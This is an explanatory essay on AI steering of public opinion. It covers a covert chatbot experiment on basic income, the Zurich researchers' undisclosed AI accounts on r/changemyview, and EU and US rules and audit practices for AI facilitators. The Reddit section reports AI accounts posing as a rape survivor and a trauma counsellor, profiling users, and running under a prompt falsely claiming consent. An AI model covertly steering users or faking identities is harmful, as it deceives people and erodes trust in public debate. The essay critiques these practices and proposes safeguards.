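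Researchers recruited American voters to use a chatbot they had built, and after four weeks randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions. For the next eight weeks, one version covertly looked for natural openings to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. This moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved others by 0.36, about ten times as much, although the researchers measured that effect immediately afterwards. If people had been voting on a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert chatbot would have moved support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

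The covert version had so little effect partly because the subject seldom came up. Four in ten of its users never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added prompts about the economy to everyone's home page. In an earlier test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to be either favourable or balanced. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Covert steering could therefore have a larger effect than in the main experiment on subjects that users often raise themselves, such as the candidates in the last week of an election campaign.

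Anyone who finds an effect encouraging when the aim is good should also find an effect of the same size worrying when the aim is bad. Stray and colleagues consider a reduction in polarisation of 0.027 standard deviations worthwhile, while Velez and colleagues describe a shift of 0.034 as modest, although the two outcomes are different.

A stronger argument for depolarising feeds is that refusing to build them would not take power away from anyone, because X and Meta would still decide what people see. This is true, but the purpose of a feed still matters because it can change what the public accepts. A company caught deliberately shifting opinion now risks a scandal, but people who have grown used to benevolent steering might object less when an owner starts to pursue other aims.

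### Telling manipulation from persuasion

Another objection is that guidance bypasses people's reasoning when they do not notice it. Steering is an effect that can occur without manipulation, which is a deliberate act. The facilitators that apparently moved money between charities may have steered the groups, but nobody had told the facilitators to favour any charity.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, define epistemic manipulation as "the structured activation of predictable inferential shortcuts", such as judging a question by one vivid case. This covers too much, because a flood victim who describes losing a house also offers a vivid case. It also leaves out a carefully reasoned argument from someone who is lying about who they are. The following definitions sort such cases better:

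- **Persuasion** is trying to bring someone to a particular conclusion by giving reasons they can examine, without misleading them about who is speaking or why.
- **Facilitation** is helping people exchange and examine reasons without trying to bring them to a particular conclusion.
- **Manipulation** is deliberately changing what someone thinks or feels by misleading them about something they would want to take into account, or by a method that works around their judgement.

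By one test, a tool is probably manipulative if its effect depends on people not knowing exactly how it works or what it is for. The test is imperfect, because some people reject anything labelled as AI, and a frightening image can affect people who know why they are seeing it.

Using a disclosed bot to add missing arguments to a debate is facilitation, and the bot that Vuk and colleagues tested worked about as well with an AI label as without one. But whether such a bot is facilitating depends on the list of arguments it draws from. An owner who filled the list with arguments for the power station would be using the bot to persuade people if they did so openly, and to manipulate people if they called the list balanced.

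A feed that demotes angry posts without telling users is harder to classify. It contains no false statements and need not favour either side of an issue. However, people use their feeds to judge what others think, and someone who no longer sees angry posts may conclude that hardly anyone objects. Unlike a spam filter, such a feed may be meant to change how people feel about each other. If the company conceals that purpose, the feed is mildly manipulative. Publishing the rule and letting users turn it off would remove most of the objection. Nobody knows how much of the feed's effect would then remain, because Stray and colleagues did not tell participants which feed they had.

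A chatbot told to moderate someone's view is persuading rather than manipulating if it is open about its aim. Walter's bot was a mixed case, because it argued openly for the middle option but followed hidden, one-sided instructions. Anyone who took it for an impartial adviser was mistaken on an important point. The covert chatbot in the basic income experiment was clearly manipulative, because it depended on users not noticing what it was doing. Both experiments used volunteers, so they are easier to defend than using the same tools in a public product.

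### Undisclosed AI on r/changemyview

On Reddit's r/changemyview forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Anyone can award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted comments in these debates through AI accounts. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed an archive of 1,532 of those comments, from 33 accounts.

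For each post, the researchers' software generated sixteen possible replies, used a language model to choose the best, and published it after a random delay. To personalise some replies, another model first searched the person's posting history for clues to their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes that model's instructions, which included the false statement that the users had given informed consent.

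The accounts claimed, among other things, to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43 per cent of the comments claimed some such identity or experience. They also found appeals to direct personal experience in 65 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the lower figure, so the exact share is uncertain. According to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the researchers found the AI three to six times more successful than humans at changing minds. But a delta is a rough measure, because someone may award one for a good argument and still hold their original opinion a week later.

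The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March, after it had ended, and the moderators told the community on 26 April in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). The forum bans undisclosed AI, and the moderators said they would have refused permission. The moderators objected to the false identities, the profiling, and the researchers' switch from the "values based" arguments that the ethics commission had approved to personalised ones without consulting it again. The moderators asked the university for an apology, an internal review and an effort to prevent publication.

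The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the study. As Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports, they argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

The university at first gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, but it called the risks minimal and said suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It later told 404 Media that its ethics committee had given the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university promised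 a detailed investigation.

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist interviewed by Horizons, says researchers may do without consent if the risks are no greater than those of daily life, no other method could answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. She says they must also tell participants about the study as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst thinks posing as a trauma therapist probably put the Zurich experiment outside the low-risk category. The participants learned about the experiment from the moderators more than a month after it ended.

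It is less clear whether another method could have answered the question. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum, but the forum's users cannot respond to new arguments in a downloaded copy. Researchers could also recruit people to use a research tool and conceal only what it will argue, as in the basic income experiment. This still deceives participants, but they know they are in a study.

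Hurst adds that research within a community requires permission from those who look after it, just as a study in a school requires permission from the school. Individual consent would not be enough, because undisclosed bots can damage trust among people who never spoke to one. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell quoted by Retraction Watch, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if people no longer trusted that they were talking to humans.

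The researchers' best defence is that people on r/changemyview had asked for someone to change their minds. But they had agreed to be persuaded by other people, under rules that banned undisclosed AI. Readers who give weight to a survivor's account of abuse assume that the survivor exists. Consenting to persuasion therefore does not mean consenting to manipulation, and this would still be true if the bots had been trying to make people more moderate.

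Platforms also change what people read without asking them. When X gave more weight to replies from friends in 2026, its head of product didn't explain the change publicly until the following month. The change was much less serious than the Zurich experiment because it involved no false identities or invented trauma. But it affected far more people, and they could avoid it only by giving up the algorithmic feed.

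## Safeguards in law and design

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain how they rank posts, but European law probably did not oblige X to announce that it had given more weight to replies from friends. The DSA has applied in full since February 2024, and its strictest duties fall on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The EU's AI Act covers AI systems more generally, and most of its relevant parts have applied since August 2026. Designers can also add safeguards that neither law requires.

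### Reasons, appeals and error rates

When a classifier removes a harmless post, the user who wrote it may not know why or how to get it back. Under the DSA text published by the Council of the European Union, a platform must tell users why it removed, hid or demoted something and whether software was involved. Except on small platforms, users then have at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, so software alone cannot make it. Users can also go to an independent dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide. Its decisions do not bind the platform, but the platform pays the fees if the user wins.

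An appeal process can correct a wrongful removal only if the post's author appeals. In the earlier example, a classifier wrongly removed 19,900 harmless posts. If one author in ten appealed and reviewers restored nine in ten of those posts, 91 per cent of the mistakes would remain. Reviewers also make mistakes, and the people who submitted their deleted Arabic posts to researchers rarely got their restrictions lifted. The European Commission enforces the DSA against the largest platforms. In October 2025 it made a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. That would be a serious flaw for posts whose meaning depends on context, such as a prayer for a dead political leader.

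The duty to give reasons applies when a platform restricts a post for being illegal or breaking its terms. But if a depolarising feed ranks an angry comment lower only because it scored badly for compassion, the platform seems to owe the commenter no explanation. Notifying everyone whose post ranks low would be impractical, but a platform could publish the qualities it penalises and let users look up their posts' scores.

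The DSA also requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language, which should show whether a classifier works well in German but badly in Maltese. But Arabic is not an official EU language, so the breakdown would not reveal the kind of failure Arabic speakers have complained about.

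### Publishing what a feed is for

People cannot object to a ranking system's aim if they do not know what that aim is. The DSA requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems and explain why some matter more than others. However, according to the law firm Freshfields, platforms do not have to list every parameter or disclose how much weight each one has. X could therefore have listed "replies" as a parameter in the same words before and after its change.

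A stronger safeguard is to publish the tool's objective and its actual instructions, with a dated record of changes. The audit of Grok by Tsirtsis and colleagues depended on X's published guidelines. Reading the guidelines alone would probably not have revealed the pro-life lean, so publishing instructions helps only if somebody tests them. Outsiders also need assurance that the published version is the one in use. The DSA lets regulators, but not the public, demand an explanation of how a large platform's algorithms work and how the company tests them.

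Publishing how a tool works can also help people manipulate it. Someone who knows that a facilitator repeats every figure mentioned in a budget discussion could suggest an extreme figure early. Fixing that weakness before publishing is better than keeping it secret, because regular users would eventually discover it.

### Letting users choose

Letting users choose how content is ranked is meant to stop a company from imposing one ranking on everybody. The largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a user's interests. If a platform offers several rankings, users must be able to switch between them easily in the part of the site where the ranking appears.

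This lets people opt out of personalised ranking, but there is little reason to expect it to reduce polarisation. The usual alternative is a chronological feed, which did not measurably reduce polarisation in the Meta studies. Platforms could offer more useful choices, such as a feed with less hostility or one based on what readers say they want to see. Milli and colleagues tested the second option and found less anger and hostility towards the other side, but it may also have strengthened echo chambers.

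The default still matters because many people never change their settings. User choice therefore protects better against the abuse of power than against polarisation.

### Assessing harm to public debate

A feed can harm public debate even if every post in it is legal. The largest platforms must therefore assess at least once a year whether their services could foreseeably harm civic discourse or elections, and take reasonable measures against any such risks. Before launching new features likely to have a critical impact, they must assess those too. An independent auditor, paid by the platform, checks compliance every year, and the platform publishes the results with confidential parts removed.

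It is unclear how well this can work for polarisation, because the DSA does not define harm to civic discourse. One company could cite the Meta studies to argue that its feed does little harm, while another could cite the experiments on X to argue that hostile posts are harmful. Assessments can also be repeated without much improvement. The European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) that the risk from scam advertisements had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports. A feed's effect on hostility is small and hard to measure, unlike the financial losses from scams, which investigators can count.

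Enforcement against feeds has so far focused on compulsive use. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found TikTok's design addictive, naming its personalised recommender among the causes (Loyens & Loeff, *The Commission takes the lead*). It reached a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook in July. In the case closest to political debate, the Commission announced an investigation of Grok's use on X and extended its existing inquiry into how X manages the risks of its recommender systems (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

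### Access for outside researchers

Companies know far more about their feeds than anyone else, and *Regulating high-reach AI* notes that their terms of service have hampered independent research. The DSA requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to publicly visible data. Since 29 October 2025, detailed rules have also allowed controlled access to some non-public data, according to Politis' *Commission Warns Of Possible DSA Sanctions After Findings On Meta And TikTok*.

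The duty to give researchers access to data has the clearest record of enforcement. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for breaching this duty, in the first fine under the DSA. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* describes X's procedures for researchers as full of obstacles. The other breaches concerned deceptive blue checkmarks and an inadequate archive of advertisements (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix data access and the archive, according to Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*. The fine seems to have had some effect, although an accepted plan does not prove that researchers can now get the data they need.

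Data access also does not give researchers the right to run experiments. They can see which posts people received and how they reacted, but to learn how a feed affects opinions, they usually need to give different people different feeds. Browser extensions let them do this without the company's permission, as in the experiments on hostile posts.

An audit by browser extension can check a company's claims about its own feed, but it covers only volunteers and usually misses what they see on their phones. It also cannot detect posts that the platform removed before anyone saw them. To find those, auditors would need authors to record what they published and readers to record what reached them. Combining official data with independent recordings would be more reliable than using either alone, because each could reveal gaps in the other.

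### Bans and labels under the AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and materially distort behaviour by impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also be significantly harmful, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban has applied since February 2025, but formal enforcement began only on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. There is therefore little record to judge it by.

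The ban is better suited to deliberate, serious abuse than to the steering that researchers have measured, much of which the harm threshold would probably exclude. The chatbot that covertly argued against basic income was deceptive, but it would be hard to call such a small shift in survey answers significant harm. The facilitators that seemed to move money between charities would probably fall outside the ban too, because nobody had designed them to manipulate the groups.

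Since August, providers have also had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

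Disclosure is a direct remedy for bots that pose as people, like those on r/changemyview, and the experiments with the argument bot suggest that it need not make a facilitator less useful. But everyone in the basic income experiment knew they were using a chatbot and did not know that it was trying to change their views. A facilitator should therefore disclose both that it is a machine and what it aims to do.

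### AI that edits or explains posts

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that both laws may not cover software that changes a debate by editing or explaining what people write. Providers of general-purpose models must document their testing, but the AI Act does not clearly require them to test whether an edit moves a post towards one side. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess systemic risks, but the researchers think this duty is unlikely to cover slanted edits, because these need not be false, illegal or discriminatory.

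The Act's high-risk category covers AI intended to influence elections or voting. The researchers conclude that it does not cover a button for improving posts, because the button has no such stated purpose. Even for covered systems, the high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*.

The labelling rules leave another gap. Anyone who uses AI to write or alter text published to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that this duty would usually apply to the platform itself. The separate marking rule exempts standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter the meaning. Whether a polished post is exempt may depend on how much its meaning has shifted, which the provider has not measured.

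Their argument about the DSA is less convincing. They doubt that judges would treat slanted edits as a systemic risk without evidence that the edits affect political opinion. But the Act covers foreseeable effects on civic discourse and mentions any relevant algorithmic system, so a platform arguably has to investigate before anyone has proved harm. The Commission's investigation of Grok also shows that it considers the Act to cover AI features within a platform. The more serious problem may be that nobody has specified a test. A regulator could require platforms to run a balanced set of posts through such a feature and publish how often it changes or favours each side's position.

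### American law and the risk of censorship

In the United States, constitutional protection for free speech limits what the government can require. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 to restrict moderation by large platforms, which supporters of the laws accused of censoring conservatives. NetChoice, a technology trade association, challenged both laws. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not properly considered everything the laws covered.

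Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion also gave guidance on how to decide the cases. She wrote that a platform makes expressive choices, much as a newspaper editor does, when it selects and orders posts according to its own content standards. A state may not override those choices merely to create what it considers a better balance of opinion. Three justices who agreed with the outcome objected that this guidance was unnecessary and not binding.

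Under the majority's reasoning, a law forcing Facebook to adopt a bridging feed would probably be unconstitutional, and so would a law prohibiting one. The Court did not decide how to treat a feed that responds only to users' behaviour and applies no content standards. A feed designed to promote civility may therefore have stronger protection than one designed only to maximise clicks. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also asked whether a person has made an expressive choice when a company tells an AI to remove "hateful" posts and the AI decides what that means. Her question has become more pressing as LLMs replace human reviewers.

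Disclosure rules have a better chance of surviving a legal challenge, but the Court told judges to consider whether having to explain individual moderation decisions would unduly burden a platform's expression. The DSA requires such explanations, so an American law copying that requirement might not survive. Voluntary design choices may therefore matter more in the United States.

Laws meant to protect debate can also give officials power over it. In December 2025 the US government imposed visa restrictions on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and several campaigners against online hate and disinformation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of belonging to a "global censorship-industrial complex". Kaye (2026), a law professor and former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, replies in *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters* that the European rules involve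 no censorship or viewpoint discrimination.

The fine on X supports Kaye's account, since none of the three breaches concerned the opinions on the platform. But the law could still be abused later. "Negative effects on civic discourse" is a vague standard, and a company facing a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover might suppress lawful posts to avoid it. In a serious crisis, the Commission can also require platforms to take measures for up to three months, although the platforms choose which ones.

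It would help if the European Commission published its decisions promptly, so that people could check whether enforcement favours one side. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, reports that the Commission did not publish its decision against X. The public could read it only because a Republican-led committee of the US House of Representatives released it. It would also help if regulators required evidence and fair procedures without prescribing a balance of opinions. The Florida and Texas laws show that a law presented as a defence against censorship can also give a government influence over debate.

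### Seeing and contesting a summary

An AI mediator can misrepresent people without removing anything they wrote. The simplest remedy is to show participants the draft and let them correct it. The Habermas Machine did this in its critique stage, and participants usually preferred the revised statement. Tessler and colleagues recommend building fairness rules into such systems and continuously checking that statements reflect what people contributed.

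In a large consultation, few people would read a long report to find out whether it included their point. The software could instead show each person the sentence that is supposed to represent them, with a link to their original comment. A human should handle any dispute, since the model might repeat its mistake. This check would catch errors about individuals more reliably than it would catch bias in a summary that is accurate line by line but presents one side's case more attractively.

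People may also object to the rule that combines their views. Tessler and colleagues cite the redesign of the US system for allocating donated kidneys, in which patients and others affected helped change the formula through public consultation. The process took 20 years, far too long for most decisions, but it shows that people without technical training can help design an algorithm. Participants in AI mediation could at least choose the voting rule before they know which statement it would favour.

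### Why satisfied participants may still have been steered

Steering is hard for participants to notice because they experience only one version of their discussion. If a group gives a charity 28 per cent of the budget, its members cannot know that they would have given it 33 per cent without the facilitator. Surveying them would not reveal this, even if everyone answered honestly. In the charity experiment, participants reported equally high satisfaction with the outcome whether or not they had a facilitator, although some allocations differed.

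Steering might even increase satisfaction. A facilitator that quickly proposes a compromise can save people an awkward argument, and they may be grateful for it. Parisi and colleagues found that people who felt more invested in the outcome were more likely to prefer having a facilitator, so participants who care about the decision will not necessarily be more suspicious.

The researchers therefore recommend evaluating outcomes, process and perceptions separately. To test outcomes, an organiser can randomly assign groups to discuss with or without the tool and compare their decisions. Transcripts can show who spoke, which arguments the tool repeated and whether it introduced new proposals. Surveys can still show whether people felt respected or would take part again.

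A difference in outcomes is a warning sign but doesn't prove steering, because a good facilitator might also change the outcome by drawing out arguments that people would otherwise have kept to themselves. One way to investigate is to randomly assign groups to facilitators built on different models. If the groups' opinions shift in different directions depending on the model, the tool is probably responsible.

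### A checklist for a city consultation

Suppose the city nearest to the proposed nuclear power station wants an AI facilitator for an online consultation. It recruits 2,000 residents and divides them into 400 groups of five. Before and after the discussion, everyone rates their support for the station from 0 to 100. The city could proceed as follows:

1. **Publish the aim.** The facilitator should help residents exchange reasons and record their disagreements. If the city expects to earn money from the station, supporters and opponents should jointly approve the instructions.
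2. **Limit the role.** The facilitator may summarise, invite quiet people to speak and raise missing arguments from a list that both camps have checked. It may not suggest a level of support or ask the group to confirm a decision.
3. **Tell people what they are joining.** The invitation should identify the facilitator as AI, link to its instructions and offer a human-led session, whose results the city analyses separately. Organisers should ask about attitudes to AI when recruiting, so that they can tell whether sceptics are staying away.
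4. **Test it before launch.** Staff run the facilitator on practice discussions, then reverse the positions and run it again. Readers from both camps check whether it treats equivalent arguments alike, including arguments in dialect or non-standard language.
5. **Keep a comparison group.** The city randomly assigns 200 groups to use the facilitator and 200 to talk without it.
6. **Let residents correct the record.** Each participant sees how the summary represents them and has a week to object. A person decides disputed cases, and the city publishes how many objections it received and upheld.
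7. **Allow an outside audit.** A university receives anonymised transcripts with participants' consent, along with every version of the instructions and the name of the model.
8. **Decide in advance what would stop its use.** The city sets a limit for the difference in support between the two sets of groups, and states which results it will use if the difference exceeds that limit.

The comparison needs enough groups to detect a shift that matters. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual significance level, the smallest detectable difference is roughly

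2.8 × s × √(2/n)

where s is the standard deviation of the group averages and n is the number of groups in each condition. If s is 15 points, the city could detect a difference of about 4 points. With only 100 residents, or ten groups in each condition, it could reliably detect only differences of about 19 points. A small consultation could therefore miss substantial steering, and its organisers would have to rely more on the earlier tests and the transcripts.

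Suppose the groups with the facilitator finish with average support of 54 and average satisfaction of 4.6 out of 5, compared with 48 and 4.3 in the groups without it. On satisfaction alone, the city would have reason to use the facilitator everywhere. But the difference in support is 6 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 9. If the city had set its limit at 4 points, it would report the result from the unfacilitated groups and ask the auditors to find out why the facilitated groups became more favourable to the station.
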